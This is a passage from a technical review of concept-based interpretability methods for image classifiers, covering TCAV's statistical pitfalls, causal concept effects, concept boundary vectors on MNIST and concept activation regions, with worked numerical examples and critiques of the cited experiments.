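Pfau, Young and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Semantic Interpretability*, tested this with concepts that seemed unrelated to the class, using colours for *apron* and textures for *great white shark*. Under the t-test, the concepts were significant in every layer examined. They propose instead a permutation test, which shuffles the concept labels among the images, fits a vector to the shuffled labels, and repeats this many times. The p-value is the share of these meaningless vectors whose scores are at least as far from neutral as the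 real vector's. With this test and their own version of the score, false positives fell to 5 per cent for aprons and 13 per cent for sharks, and to zero after correction for multiple tests.

Part of the improvement came from the new score, which uses a step of fixed length instead of the gradient. With the permutation test but the original kind of score, 60 per cent of the shark results were still positive. Some of these "false" positives could be real, because GoogLeNet may use texture to recognise sharks. But a test that gives a positive result for every concept in every layer cannot separate relevant concepts from irrelevant ones.

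### Why the last hidden layer gives only 0 or 1

Another weakness of the TCAV score is that it can only be 0 or 1 at the layer just before the output layer. The logit is a linear function of that layer's activations, w · h + b, so its gradient is w for every image, and the sensitivity w · v is the same for every image too. Pfau and colleagues noted this, and Aslam and colleagues proved it formally.

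Suppose the class weights are (2, −1). For the concept vector (0.6, 0.8), the sensitivity is 2 × 0.6 − 0.8 = 0.4, so the score is 1. For (0.4, 0.917), the sensitivity is 0.8 − 0.917 = −0.117, so the score is 0. The two vectors are only about 13 degrees apart, which is less than the average angle between FastCAV and SVM vectors for the same concept in Schmalwasser and colleagues' comparison. A researcher could therefore get the opposite result by fitting the concept vector with another method.

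The 64-number layer of Walker's MNIST network is a layer of this kind. The images of a digit have no effect on a TCAV score computed there, so the score contains no information about how they differ. The number w · v is more useful because it at least shows how strongly the logit responds.

Averaging over runs can hide the problem. Aslam and colleagues computed scores for *necktie* in networks that sort portraits into blond and not blond. In the last block of Inception v3, a large photograph classifier, 30 runs with SVM vectors gave an average score of 0.533 for the class *not blond*, with a standard deviation of 0.507. Sixteen scores of 1 and 14 scores of 0 would produce these figures. The only step between this block and the output layer is average pooling, which replaces each grid of activations with its mean. Pooling is linear, so the logit is still linear in the block's activations.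 The average of 0.533 therefore reflects disagreement between vectors, although it looks as if the concept matters for about half of the portraits. After the pooling step, all 30 runs gave a score of 1.

### The caption experiment

Checking whether TCAV scores are right requires a network whose use of a concept is known. To train such networks, Kim and colleagues took photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers and wrote a word at the bottom of each. A noise parameter p set the chance that a random word replaced the correct caption. (They also describe p as the chance that caption and class agree, which contradicts their examples.) They trained four networks with different values of p. The captions alone were enough to classify every picture at p = 0 but were useless at p = 1.

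They then tested each network on pictures without captions. The accuracy on these pictures served as an approximate ground truth, with high accuracy meaning that the network can rely on the object and low accuracy meaning that it had depended on the caption. For the TCAV scores, they computed one vector from each class's pictures and another from captions on a background of shuffled pixels.

The scores roughly matched the ground truth. All four networks recognised cabs mainly by the object, and the object's TCAV score was high for all of them. For cucumbers, the networks relied more on the object as the captions became noisier, and the object's score rose too. The ground truth is approximate because pictures without captions are unlike anything in the training set, which alone could lower accuracy. With so few networks and classes, the experiment shows that TCAV can detect a large shift in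 what a network relies on, but provides little evidence about small effects.

Kim and colleagues also asked 50 people to judge the same question from saliency maps, a common type of heatmap. Each person saw maps for a network trained with either no noise or full noise, and rated the importance of the object and the caption. Participants got the right answer 52 per cent of the time, when guessing would give 50 per cent. They were very confident about as often when wrong as when right. This is good evidence against relying on those maps, but it doesn't directly compare them with TCAV, because the participants never interpreted TCAV scores.

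### Making the score steadier and cheaper

*On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (Wenkmann and Garreau, 2025) shows that the variance of a concept activation vector falls in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of random images. The variance of the TCAV score, however, often falls at first and then levels off. Wenkmann and Garreau attribute this to borderline images, whose sensitivity is so close to zero that a tiny change in the vector can reverse its sign.

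Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026), in *α-TCAV*, model this mathematically. For a single image, suppose the sensitivity varies from one probe set to the next along a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ²/N. The chance that it comes out positive is

Φ(√N μ / σ),

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. If μ is positive or negative, this chance approaches 1 or 0 as N grows, and the image's vote becomes stable. If μ is zero, the chance stays at one half however many images the researcher collects. The variance of the vote then stays at 1/4, the highest possible for a number between 0 and 1.

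α-TCAV replaces the yes-or-no vote with Φ(αS), a number between 0 and 1 that changes smoothly with the sensitivity S. The score for a class is the average over its images. The number α controls how sharply the vote responds, and a very large α brings back the original score. Schnoor and colleagues recommend two choices.

The first is α = √N/σ, which divides the sensitivity by its standard error, the typical size of its random variation. The vote is then the probability that the true sensitivity is positive, if we assume nothing about it beforehand. For example, with a standard error of 0.04, a sensitivity of 0.02 gives a vote of 0.69 and −0.02 gives 0.31. The original method would give 1 and 0. The standard error differs between images, so the method estimates it for each one.

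The usual practice is to split the random images into several batches, compute a score from each, and average the scores. The second choice imitates this with a single vector fitted to all the images. It gives the same average result, and under the model its variance is never larger. For a neutral concept and five batches, the variance of one image's vote falls from 0.05 to 0.032.

This contradicts the advice of Wenkmann and Garreau, who recommend several runs with a modest number of images each. Their advice makes sense for the original score, where a vote can only be 0 or 1 and averaging is the only way to reduce its variance. With a smooth vote, splitting the images across runs only makes each vector noisier. However, the proof assumes normally distributed variation and a known standard error, which in practice must be estimated from the same limited data.

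Neither choice of α makes a neutral concept's score converge as N grows, because α grows with √N. With the first choice, the vote for an image with μ = 0 is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, whatever the size of the probe set. Its variance is 1/12, a third of the original 1/4. The benefit is that a vote of 0.6 no longer counts as a definite yes.

Schnoor and colleagues tested the method on photographs of birds, with ten attributes, ten species and 250 redrawn probe sets per setting. The second choice of α had the lowest variance, and the original score had the highest. The ranking of the concepts hardly changed, so the method mainly affects how much confidence a reader should place in each score. The tests compared the scores with a reference vector computed from more images, so they could not show whether that vector matched the attribute's actual effect on the activations.

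At the last hidden layer, α-TCAV makes the score change gradually between 0 and 1 instead of jumping, but the score still doesn't depend on the class's images. If the standard error in the earlier example is 0.3, the vectors (0.6, 0.8) and (0.4, 0.917) get scores of 0.91 and 0.35 with the first choice of α.

Aslam and colleagues use the same property to reduce computation. In their method, E-TCAV, a single dot product w · v gives the score at the last hidden layer without running the class's images through the network. They then use this score as an estimate for the layers shortly before the last one. This saved between 12.5 and 31.9 per cent of the running time in their timings, depending on the network and layer. They usually recommend the difference of means for the vector v.

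The estimate is only as good as the agreement between layers. Agreement, measured as 1 minus the average difference in TCAV scores, was mostly above 0.75 for the last few layers of three large networks, with large exceptions. On synthetic pictures of geometric shapes, for example, agreement in Inception v3 fell from 0.96 one layer back to 0.24 four layers back.

In ResNet50 and Inception v3, agreement between the last block and the pooled layer after it was 1.000 on three of the four image collections. Pooling the difference of two averages gives the same result as taking the difference of two pooled averages, so the sensitivities must match if the images are the same. Comparisons with earlier layers are more informative. For a small MNIST network, the time saved is negligible, and a convolutional layer may not agree with the last hidden layer.

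### Editing the picture instead

All these scores depend on a movement in latent space, and the classifier may never meet the activations that result. The alternative is to change the concept in the picture and run the whole network again. Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, define the causal concept effect as

E[f(I) | do(C = 1)] − E[f(I) | do(C = 0)].

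Here f(I) is the classifier's output for image I, usually the probability of a class, and E is the average over images. The term do(C = 1) means that someone has put the concept into the picture and changed nothing else. Comparing pictures that happen to have the concept with pictures that don't would also pick up every other difference between the two groups.

Their simplest test uses pictures of a single bar. The class is its direction, horizontal or vertical, and the concept is its colour, red or green. Recolouring a bar is easy, so the true effect is known exactly. Goyal and colleagues trained small networks on sets in which colour and direction were correlated to different degrees:

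| Horizontal bars that are red | Vertical bars that are red | Causal concept effect | TCAV score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 0.00 | 0.76 |
| 90% | 10% | 0 | 1.0 |
| 99% | 50% | 0.39 | 0.96 |
| 98% | 2% | 0.47 | 0.96 |
| 99% | 1% | 0.58 | 1.00 |

In the first two cases the network ignored colour, yet the TCAV score suggested that colour mattered, probably because the colour vector also encoded the bar's direction. The other rows are weaker evidence against TCAV than they seem. A TCAV score counts images and a causal concept effect measures a change in probability, so 0.96 and 0.39 can both be correct. However, the TCAV score cannot distinguish a network that depends heavily on colour from one that ignores it, since both can score 1.

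Goyal and colleagues found a similar gap on a coloured version of MNIST, in which each digit had its own typical colour. As they weakened the link between digit and colour, the true effect of recolouring fell from 0.094 to 0.058, on a scale that ends at 0.2, while their TCAV-based measure fell from 0.16 to 0.117. The colour effect was larger in a deep ResNet than in a network with two convolutional layers and one linear layer.

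A latent step and an edit can disagree because of correlated concepts, but also because the concept vector doesn't match how the concept changes the activations. In the four-image example from the discussion of pattern CAVs, adding the concept to a picture shifts the activations by (1, 0), while the maximum-margin classifier's vector points along (1, −1). Suppose the output weights for a class are (1, 3). Adding the concept raises the logit by 1 in every picture, but a step along (1, −1) lowers it, because 1 − 3 = −2, so the TCAV score is 0. The difference of means is (1, 0) and gives a score of 1. The derivative is correct for both vectors, but only the difference of means matches the effect of adding the concept.

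Pfau and colleagues used edits to check scores for individual images. They gave the clothes in Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures, new textures such as spirals and zigzags, and blended one texture into another to measure how sensitive each prediction was. Given two images, their fixed-length step identified the more sensitive one 64 per cent of the time, compared with 53 per cent for the gradient. On microscope images of tissue, where they changed the contrast, the figures were 92 and 45 per cent. Both tissue figures come from the layer where the gradient did worst, and in the three other layers they tested, the gradient reached 68 to 70 per cent. The test also goes beyond TCAV's intended use, because Kim and colleagues designed it to describe whole classes rather than rank single images.

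Editing is harder with ordinary photographs. Goyal and colleagues trained a generator, which produces pictures from labels and a random code, and then changed only the concept label. On coloured MNIST, the method's estimates were within 0.005 of the true effect. For the bars, the true effect was 0.39, and one version of the method estimated 0.44 while another estimated 0.04. A generator learns from the same correlated pictures as the classifier, so it may change other properties along with the concept. Goyal and colleagues suggest checking it with a concept that should have no effect, such as a random mark unrelated to the class. On coloured MNIST, the estimate for such a mark was 0.003.

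The definition assumes that we can change the concept and keep everything else the same, but this is not possible for some concepts. We can recolour a digit without changing its shape, but closing the open curves of a 3 to add loops turns it into an 8. The logit for 8 would presumably rise, and we could not tell whether the network had responded to the loops or to the whole digit.

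## What do concept vectors show when each digit is a concept?

The ten MNIST digits are convenient concepts for testing a method because the classifier has a logit for each one. If a vector leads from 8 to 0, a step along it should raise the logit for 0 and lower the logit for 8. In *Concept Boundary Vectors*, Walker computed a vector from every digit to every other (90 ordered pairs) and compared a new kind of relative concept vector with relative CAVs.

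Walker used the small network described earlier, recording the 64 activations of its hidden layer for each image and keeping only the images that the network classified correctly.

### Fitting a vector to the boundary

Many linear classifiers separate two digits about equally well but point in different directions. A CAV can therefore depend on the random weights its training starts from, as Walker notes in a short summary of the work. The concept boundary vector instead uses the places where the activations of the two digits come closest. It is based on the hypothesis that much of the relationship between two concepts lies in the shape of the boundary between them.

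For the vector from 8 to 0, the method has four steps:

1. For each 0, find the 8 with the nearest activations. For each 8, find the nearest 0.
2. Keep a 0 and its nearest 8 only if that 0 is also the nearest 0 to some 8. Keep an 8 and its nearest 0 only if that 8 is also the nearest 8 to some 0.
3. In each remaining pair, subtract the activations of the 8 from those of the 0 and scale the result to length 1. This gives a boundary normal vector.
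4. Fit one vector that has the highest possible average cosine similarity to all the boundary normal vectors.

The second step removes images deep inside a cluster. Such an image has a nearest neighbour among the other digit's images, but it is not the nearest neighbour of any of them. (The printed pseudocode goes through the same list of pairs twice, and would keep every 0 with its nearest 8. The written description matches the steps above, so this is probably a misprint.)

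Walker fits the vector in 10,000 small optimisation steps, but the best answer has a simple formula. For a vector v of length 1 and boundary normals n₁ to n_k, the average cosine similarity is

(v · n₁ + … + v · n_k) / k = v · n̄,

where n̄ is the average of the normals. This is highest when v points along n̄. A concept boundary vector is therefore an average of differences, like the difference of means, except that it uses only the nearest pairs and gives each pair equal weight.

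In the four-image example from the discussion of pattern CAVs, the concept boundary vector is exactly the shift that the concept causes. The images with the concept have activations (2, 1) and (0, −1), and those without it have (1, 1) and (−1, −1). The nearest pairs are (2, 1) with (1, 1) and (0, −1) with (−1, −1). Both differences are (1, 0), so the concept boundary vector is (1, 0), whereas the maximum-margin classifier gives (1, −1). The images in each pair have the same stroke thickness, so subtracting one from the other cancels the effect of thickness.

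The concept boundary vector fails if the concept has a larger effect than thickness. Suppose adding the concept raises the first unit by 3 instead of 1, so the images with the concept are at (4, 1) and (2, −1). Only the pair (2, −1) and (1, 1) remains after the second step, and it matches a thin stroke with a thick one. The concept boundary vector then points along (1, −2), 63 degrees from the true shift. The maximum-margin direction is still 45 degrees off, and the difference of means is still correct. Nearest pairs are a good substitute for matched pairs only where the two concepts lie close together compared with the variation inside each.

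Finding the pairs is slow because the algorithm compares every image of one digit with every image of the other. With a thousand images of each, it computes a million distances, and doubling the number of images of both digits quadruples the work. In Walker's timings, the running time also grew roughly in proportion to the number of activations per image.

In return, the data determine the vector's direction more tightly. Walker rotated vectors fitted to artificial data in two and three dimensions. The similarity loss rose quickly as the vector turned, while the classifier's loss stayed low over a wide range of angles. This supports the complaint that the data only loosely determine a CAV's direction, but the example with the larger shift shows that a sharp optimum can still be in the wrong place. The data fully determine the direction of the difference of means.

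### Logit influence

To compare the two kinds of vector, Walker defines the logit influence of a vector v on a class C as the average slope of that class's logit in the direction v:

LI_C(v) = average of ∇z_C(h) · v over the images of the target digit.

This measure uses the same directional derivative as the TCAV score, but averages the sizes of the slopes instead of counting how many are positive. A vector from 8 to 0 should have a positive influence on the logit for 0, its target, and a negative influence on the logit for 8, its source.

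Walker first checked that every vector raised its target's logit more than any other logit. In almost all of the 90 cases, the concept boundary vector influenced the target more than the CAV did. It also lowered the source's logit more. Walker concludes that the concept boundary vector better represents the relationship between digits.

How much this shows depends on where the 64 numbers come from. The paper takes them after the linear layer, without specifying whether the ReLU has already removed the negative ones. If it has, the output layer receives these numbers directly and, as in the earlier discussion of TCAV scores, the slope is the same for every image:

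LI_C(v) = w_C · v.

Logit influence then measures only how well a vector lines up with the output layer's weights. The vector of length 1 with the greatest influence on the logit for 0 is w₀ scaled to that length, and we can read w₀ from the network without running it on any images. A high logit influence is therefore good evidence that a vector changes the network's answer efficiently, but weak evidence that it captures what distinguishes a 0 from an 8.

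The results for target and source may also be equivalent. The method for concept boundary vectors treats the two digits symmetrically, so the vector from 0 to 8 is the vector from 8 to 0 with its sign reversed, and the 90 vectors consist of 45 directions and their opposites. If the slope is the same for every image and the vector from 8 to 0 raises the logit for 0 by some amount, the vector from 0 to 8 must lower it by the same amount.

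### Turning a 0 into a 2

A more direct test is to push the activations of a 0 along a concept vector until the network classifies them as a 2. Walker did this with 0s from the boundary pairs, using an optimiser to search for pixel changes that would produce the same movement in latent space for each one. The altered images stayed closer to the originals with the concept boundary vector. They still looked largely like 0s, so the procedure produces adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly to fool a classifier.

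The vector also needed a smaller push when Walker repeated the test on the activations of all the 0s. Walker takes this as evidence that the advantage didn't come from overfitting to the boundary images used to fit the vector.

If the output layer receives the 64 numbers directly, however, the second result follows from the first. Let g be the amount by which a picture's logit for 0 exceeds its logit for 2. A push along v closes this gap once its length reaches

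g / ((w₂ − w₀) · v).

Suppose one vector closes the gap by 2 for each unit of length and another closes it by 1.5. A 0 with a gap of 6 needs pushes of 3 and 4, and a 0 with a gap of 12 needs pushes of 6 and 8. The ratio is 4/3 for every image, unless a third digit's logit becomes the highest on the way. The first vector's advantage would then have to be the same for images in the middle of the cluster as for those at its edge. The required push is the gap divided by the rate at which the vector closes it. That rate is the vector's influence on the target logit minus its influence on the source logit, so this test and the logit influence test measure the same property.

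If Walker recorded the activations before the ReLU, a unit with a negative activation has no effect until the push makes it positive. The ratio could then differ between images, and the test on all the 0s would be stronger evidence.

### How strong is the CAV baseline?

Logit influence depends on a vector's length as well as its direction, because doubling v doubles the slope. The formula doesn't scale the vectors to a common length, and the paper doesn't describe doing so for this comparison. Without scaling, a CAV longer than the boundary vector would seem more influential than its direction justifies, and a shorter one less. The length of a classifier's weight vector has little meaning. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) trained logistic regression without regularisation on 148 concepts in a photograph classifier, and it separated the training images perfectly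 for every concept. They use only the direction of the weights, because in such cases the loss keeps falling however large the weights grow, and the length depends on when training stops.

Even a CAV's direction can depend on how it is trained. For logistic regression without a bias, stochastic gradient descent approaches the maximum-margin direction, while Adam, another common training algorithm, can give a significantly different vector. Walker trained each CAV for 100 epochs in batches of 64 but reports no comparison of optimisers.

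The formula for Walker's CAVs also lacks the usual bias term b. It predicts the target digit whenever v · h is above zero, which forces the boundary through the origin. Schmalwasser et al. and Pahde et al. both include the bias when they define a CAV. For example, suppose the target digit's activation is (3, 1) and the source digit's is (1, 1). With a bias, the maximum-margin direction is (1, 0), which points straight from the source to the target. Without a bias, it is (1, −2), because the boundary has to pass through (0, 0) as well as between the two points. The second unit then gets a large weight even though its activation is the same for both digits.

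The effect matters most when the activations are far from the origin compared with the distance between the digits. After a ReLU, no activation is negative, so the average can't be at the origin unless every unit is always zero. Subtracting the average activation before training would largely remove the problem. If the code followed the printed formula, some of the CAVs' disadvantage may come from the missing bias.

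The most useful missing baseline is the difference of means, which needs no training or search for neighbours. In tests by Pahde and colleagues, it did better than classifier weights whether or not they centred and rescaled the activations. Without this baseline, we can't tell whether concept boundary vectors did well because they use the boundary or only because they average differences instead of fitting a classifier.

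### Which vectors resemble one another?

Vectors that point to 0 should be similar if the changes needed to produce a 0 are similar. Walker found that the cosine similarities between concept boundary vectors varied more than those between CAVs. The boundary vector from 7 to 0 resembled the one from 9 to 0 but differed from the one from 6 to 0. Walker suggests that turning a 7 into a 0 is more like turning a 9 into a 0 than turning a 6 into a 0, and that boundary vectors capture more of this kind of meaning than CAVs do.

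Geometry alone would produce some of this similarity. If three digits are equally far apart in latent space, they form an equilateral triangle, so the directions from 6 to 0 and from 7 to 0 meet at 60 degrees and have a cosine similarity of 0.5. In the equal-angle arrangement that Papyan and colleagues found after long training, every pair of vectors with the same target has this similarity. Similarity among the vectors pointing to 0 is therefore not, by itself, evidence of entanglement. Departures from 0.5 are more informative, and they mostly reveal which digits lie close together. If the 7s and 9s are neighbours, their directions to 0 must be similar. Greater variation could also come from noise, since the boundary vectors depend on fewer images.

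Walker also used persistent homology to study the shape formed by all 90 vectors. This method links points that are closer than some distance. As that distance is gradually increased, separate pieces merge, and loops form and later fill in. Pieces or loops that persist over a wide range of distances suggest real structure. Loops persisted over a wider range among the concept boundary vectors than among the CAVs. According to Walker, vectors with the same target form chains, and these chains join up.

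A second method, the mapper algorithm, divides the vectors into overlapping groups, finds clusters within each group and connects clusters that share a vector. In one setting it found 19 different clusters of CAVs and 21 of boundary vectors. In both sets, the vectors from 3 to 8 and from 5 to 8 formed a cluster. The boundary vectors from 7 to 0 and from 9 to 0 also formed a cluster. Walker suggests that the clusters of boundary vectors are more coherent.

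In all 21 boundary clusters and 18 of the 19 CAV clusters, the vectors share a target or a source. The remaining CAV cluster groups the vector from 4 to 9 with those from 6 to 3 and from 6 to 5. But the differences between ten points equally distant from one another would also produce this pattern. Each of the 90 vectors would be at 60 degrees to the eight others with the same target and the eight with the same source, and at right angles to the 56 that share neither of its digits. The pattern of shared digits is therefore little evidence about the network, though the pairing of 3 with 5 is informative.

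The vectors are easier to interpret as changes to pixels. For the direction from 8 to 0, Walker took 8s from the boundary pairs and searched for the pixel change of fixed size that moved the activations furthest along the vector. With both kinds of vector, this change mainly removed ink from the centre, where an 8 has a crossing and a 0 is empty. The result is sensible but gives no reason to prefer either method.

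### Do the vectors add up?

In some language models, adding the *king*-to-*queen* vector to the vector for the word *man* gives a point near *woman*. With this example in mind, Walker describes a test for digits called concept algebra. The vector from 1 to 2 plus the vector from 2 to 3 should resemble the vector from 1 to 3.

To score the test, Walker takes the dot product of the sum with each of the eight vectors from 1 to a digit other than 1 and 2. The test succeeds if the vector from 1 to 3 gives the highest value. There are 90 possible first steps and eight possible third digits for each, which makes 720 tests, and guessing would succeed in one out of eight. Most tests succeeded, and the success rate was much higher for boundary vectors than for CAVs. In the successful tests, the sum was also closer to the expected vector when Walker used boundary vectors.

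For differences of class means, the sum is always exact. If m₁, m₂ and m₃ are the average activations of the three digits, then

(m₂ − m₁) + (m₃ − m₂) = m₃ − m₁.

The average for 2 cancels, whatever the three averages are, so the same equation holds in a network with random weights, for the raw pixels, and even for images sorted at random into ten piles. It therefore gives no information about what the network has learned.

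Scaling each vector to length 1 before adding makes the sum inexact, but often only slightly. For example, if the means are at (0, 0), (3, 0) and (3, 4), the two steps scale to (1, 0) and (0, 1), which add up to (1, 1). The vector directly from the first mean to the third is (3, 4), and its cosine similarity to (1, 1) is 0.99.

Concept boundary vectors don't have to add up, because each one uses different images. The 1s nearest to the 2s may not be the 1s nearest to the 3s. Their success shows that the directions across the boundaries fit together roughly as if each digit had a single position in latent space. A CAV corrects for how activations vary within its two digits, and this correction changes from pair to pair, so the higher success rate of boundary vectors may only mean that they are closer to differences of means. It doesn't show that the network has learned relationships such as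 "7 is a 1 with an extra stroke".

The word example is more demanding because it involves four words. It works only if the step from *man* to *woman* resembles the step from *king* to *queen*, which is not mathematically guaranteed. In the equal-angle arrangement, the vectors between two pairs of digits with no digit in common are at right angles. A network with this arrangement would fail every analogy between four different digits, even though it would pass all 720 of Walker's tests with differences of means.

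### Testing the assumptions

Walker identifies two assumptions behind concept vectors. The activations of different concepts must be linearly separable, and the activations of a single concept must be similar enough for one vector to represent most of its meaning.

The first can hardly fail here, because Walker kept only correctly classified images and the output layer can separate two digits only with a flat boundary in the space of its inputs.

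Walker uses the complexity of the boundary as a finer measure. Ramamurthy, Varshney and Mody (2018) introduced this measure in *Topological Data Analysis of Decision Boundaries with Application to Model Selection* to match ready-made classifiers to new datasets. The method connects each point to nearby points of the other class, then links points of the same class that share such a neighbour. As the permitted distance grows, the linked points merge into fewer pieces. Walker adds up the lifetimes of these pieces, meaning the range of distances over which each stays separate. The total is large when the points along a boundary form many long-lived clumps.

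Vectors across more complex boundaries tended to have less logit influence. The correlation was significant at the 5 per cent level for both kinds of vector, with stronger evidence for the boundary vectors. But complexity here means how clumped the points are, which can differ from how curved the boundary is. Points spread evenly around a circle soon merge into one piece, even though no straight line separates the inside from the outside, while points along a straight boundary can form many clumps. The correlation therefore shows that the arrangement of points near the boundary matters, but it doesn't test whether a flat boundary is enough.

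For the second assumption, Walker uses Euclidicity, a measure from von Rohrscheidt and Rieck's *Topological Singularity Detection at Multiple Scales* (2022) that compares the neighbourhood of a point with flat space of the same dimension. It takes the data points in a ring around the point, scatters the same number of random points in a ring in flat space, and measures how much the pieces and holes of the two rings differ. It repeats this for rings of several sizes. The value is low where the neighbourhood looks flat and high at irregular points. On a doughnut-shaped surface pinched at one place, for example, the pinch has a high value because its surroundings look like two cones meeting at their tips.

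Within each digit's cluster, Euclidicity was fairly uniform in the interior and higher near the boundary. Logit influence was generally higher when a digit's interior and boundary had similar Euclidicity, or when the two digits had similar Euclidicity. Most of these associations were statistically significant, and the clearest involved the two digits' interiors.

These results are suggestive, but higher values near a boundary may have a simple cause. A point at the edge of a filled disc has neighbours on only one side, so they form half a ring with no hole in the middle. Any cluster with an edge would produce this effect, however uniform the concept is. Uniform values inside a cluster also don't show that one vector is enough. If a network placed 7s with a crossbar far from plain 7s, the values inside each group could still be uniform. The 90 pairs also reuse the same ten digits, so they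 provide much less evidence than 90 independent measurements would.

### Separation without use

Except for the vision transformer results, all these findings come from one layer of one trained network. Retraining that network from several random starting points would show whether the comparisons are stable. No later paper seems to repeat the MNIST experiments or extend concept boundary vectors.

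Walker later moved away from reading concepts directly from activations. Walker, Humayun and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Linear Centroids Hypothesis* that linear separation is necessary but not sufficient for a network to use a property. It is not sufficient because two groups can be far apart in one layer and still get the same output from a later layer, for instance if all of that layer's weights are zero. This is straightforward to prove. The proof that separation is necessary assumes that some unit switches on for all of one group and none of the other, which is a strict condition for using a property.

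A network can separate a concept without using that separation, but this can't be seen with digits, because a network that classifies them correctly must do both. Success with digit vectors is therefore weak evidence that vectors for loops or stroke thickness will work as well.

Walker and colleagues propose looking for directions among centroids instead of activations. An image's centroid is the sum of the gradients of all the outputs of some part of the network. It describes how that part responds to small changes around the image, so a property that later layers ignore should affect it less. If the part is only the output layer, which turns 64 numbers into the ten logits, the gradients are the weight vectors w₀ to w₉. Their sum is the same for every image, so the centroids would contain no information about the digits. Starting from an earlier layer avoids this, because the ReLUs in between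 set different units to zero for different images.

To test the idea, Walker and colleagues coloured Fashion-MNIST's pictures of clothes in ten colours and varied how closely colour matched the type of clothing. At each level of match, they trained five networks, then trained linear classifiers to detect the colour from the activations or the centroids. They conclude that centroids are less likely than activations to reveal a colour that the network doesn't use. Recolouring the pictures, as Goyal and colleagues did with digits, would show directly whether a network's answers depend on colour.

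## What if a concept does not lie along one direction?

Training a network to classify digits encourages a flat boundary between each pair of digits, but not between digits with loops and the rest. Crabbé and van der Schaar therefore represent a concept by a concept activation region (CAR), which can have a curved boundary or several separate pieces.

### Four animals in a square

We can put numbers on their example of tigers, zebras, lions and cows at the corners of a square. Suppose that the last hidden layer has two units and that all images of an animal produce the same activations:

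| Animal | Activations | Striped? |
|---|---|---|
| Tiger | (1, 1) | Yes |
| Zebra | (−1, −1) | Yes |
| Lion | (1, −1) | No |
| Cow | (−1, 1) | No |

The output layer can classify all four animals correctly by using each animal's activations as the weight vector for that animal's class. A tiger then has a logit of 1 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 2 for *tiger*, 0 for *lion* and *cow*, and −2 for *zebra*.

But no linear classifier can detect stripes here. Its score, w · h + b, would have to be positive for both tigers and zebras. Their activations are opposites, so their scores add up to 2b, and b would have to be positive. The scores for lions and cows also add up to 2b, but both would have to be negative, so b would have to be negative. The difference of means fails too, because the activations of striped and unstriped animals both average (0, 0).

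No vector, even one chosen by hand, could give both tigers and zebras a high TCAV score for stripes. The gradient of the tiger logit is (1, 1) and that of the zebra logit is (−1, −1), so a step in any direction changes the two logits by equal and opposite amounts.

Some concepts occupy several clusters. *Local Concept Embeddings for Analysis of Concept Distributions in Vision DNN Feature Spaces* (2023) describes a method that computes a separate vector for each image and groups similar vectors. The vectors for *car* split into groups for near, middle-distance and distant cars. A concept with several clusters can still have a single concept vector if all the clusters lie on the same side of a flat boundary. *Beyond the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) reports a different departure from a single direction in image generators, where the middle levels of ordered properties lie well off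 the straight line between the two extremes.

### From distances to a region

In the example, no line separates the striped animals from the plain ones, but any two nearby points are either both striped or both plain. Crabbé and van der Schaar base their method on this weaker condition, which they call concept smoothness. It requires that the latent space can be divided into a region where the concept is mostly present and another where it is mostly absent. Two points close together in a densely populated area should belong to the same region. Linear separability is the special case in which the boundary between the regions is flat.

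To measure closeness, they use a kernel, a function that gives a higher number for closer points. Their usual choice is the Gaussian radial kernel,

κ(h, h′) = exp(−γ²‖h − h′‖²),

which is 1 for identical points and falls towards 0 with distance. The number γ controls how fast it falls. The concept density at a point h is its average closeness to the images with the concept minus its average closeness to those without it:

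ρ(h) = (1/N) Σᵢ κ(h, hᵢ⁺) − (1/N) Σᵢ κ(h, hᵢ⁻).

Here hᵢ⁺ and hᵢ⁻ are the activations of the two groups, with N images in each. In the animal example with γ = 1, the squared distance from the tigers' point is 0 to itself, 8 to the zebras, and 4 to both the lions and the cows. The density there is

ρ(1, 1) = (1 + e⁻⁸)/2 − (e⁻⁴ + e⁻⁴)/2 ≈ 0.48.

The density is also 0.48 for zebras, and −0.48 for lions and cows. It is exactly 0 at the centre of the square, because all four animals are equally far away. It is also close to 0 far outside the square, so a density near 0 can mean either balanced evidence or no evidence nearby.

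The region of positive density could serve as the CAR, but checking a new image would mean comparing it with the whole probe set. Crabbé and van der Schaar instead fit a support vector classifier, an SVM that uses the kernel in place of a dot product. Its score is

s(h) = Σᵢ αᵢ⁺ κ(h, hᵢ⁺) − Σᵢ αᵢ⁻ κ(h, hᵢ⁻) + β.

Training determines the constant β and the weights α, which are zero for every image except the support vectors. The CAR is the region where s(h) is above zero. In the animal example, symmetry makes the four weights equal and β zero, so the CAR is the top-right and bottom-left quarters of the plane, where the two activations have the same sign.

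The TCAR score of a class is the share of its images whose activations lie in the CAR. For the concept *striped*, the score is 1 for tigers and zebras and 0 for lions and cows. Wenkmann and Garreau measured how much the score varies when the images without the concept are N randomly sampled images. In one layer of ResNet50, the variance was about 0.193/N, which gives a standard deviation of roughly 0.04 for 100 random images.

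### Rotating the latent space

If we rotate a layer's activations and adjust the next layer to undo the rotation, the network gives the same answers, so an explanation of the network should stay the same too. Crabbé and van der Schaar prove that explanations from CARs with a radial kernel do stay the same, under rotation and any other change that preserves distances. This is because the density, the weights α and the constant β depend on the activations only through distances. For instance, if we turn the square of animals by 45 degrees, its sides and diagonals keep their lengths, and the density at the tigers' point is still 0.48.

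CAVs share this property with CARs. *Attributing Learned Concepts in Neural Networks to Training Data* (2023) points out that rotating a CAV and the activations together leaves their dot product unchanged. The CAV's entries do change, so comparing the CAVs of two separately trained networks entry by entry may mean little, even if their predictions agree.

CARs are sensitive to rescaling a single unit, which changes distances. If we divide the first unit's activations by 10, tigers move to (0.1, 1) and cows to (−0.1, 1), which are almost the same point. The density for tigers falls from 0.48 to 0.02. The next layer could undo this rescaling as easily as it could undo a rotation.

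### Loops, lines and curves in MNIST

Crabbé and van der Schaar tested the method on their MNIST network, which has two convolutional layers followed by linear layers of 10 and then 5 units. For each layer and each of their four concepts (loop, vertical line, horizontal line and curvature), they fitted a CAR and a CAV to 200 training images with the concept and 200 without it, and measured accuracy on a balanced set of 100 test images. They repeated this ten times with new samples.

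CARs were more accurate than CAVs for all four concepts. The advantage was largest in the last layers, and CAR accuracy tended to rise with depth. Since a layer can't add information about the picture, the rise suggests that the network gradually arranges the digits in a way that makes the concepts easier to find.

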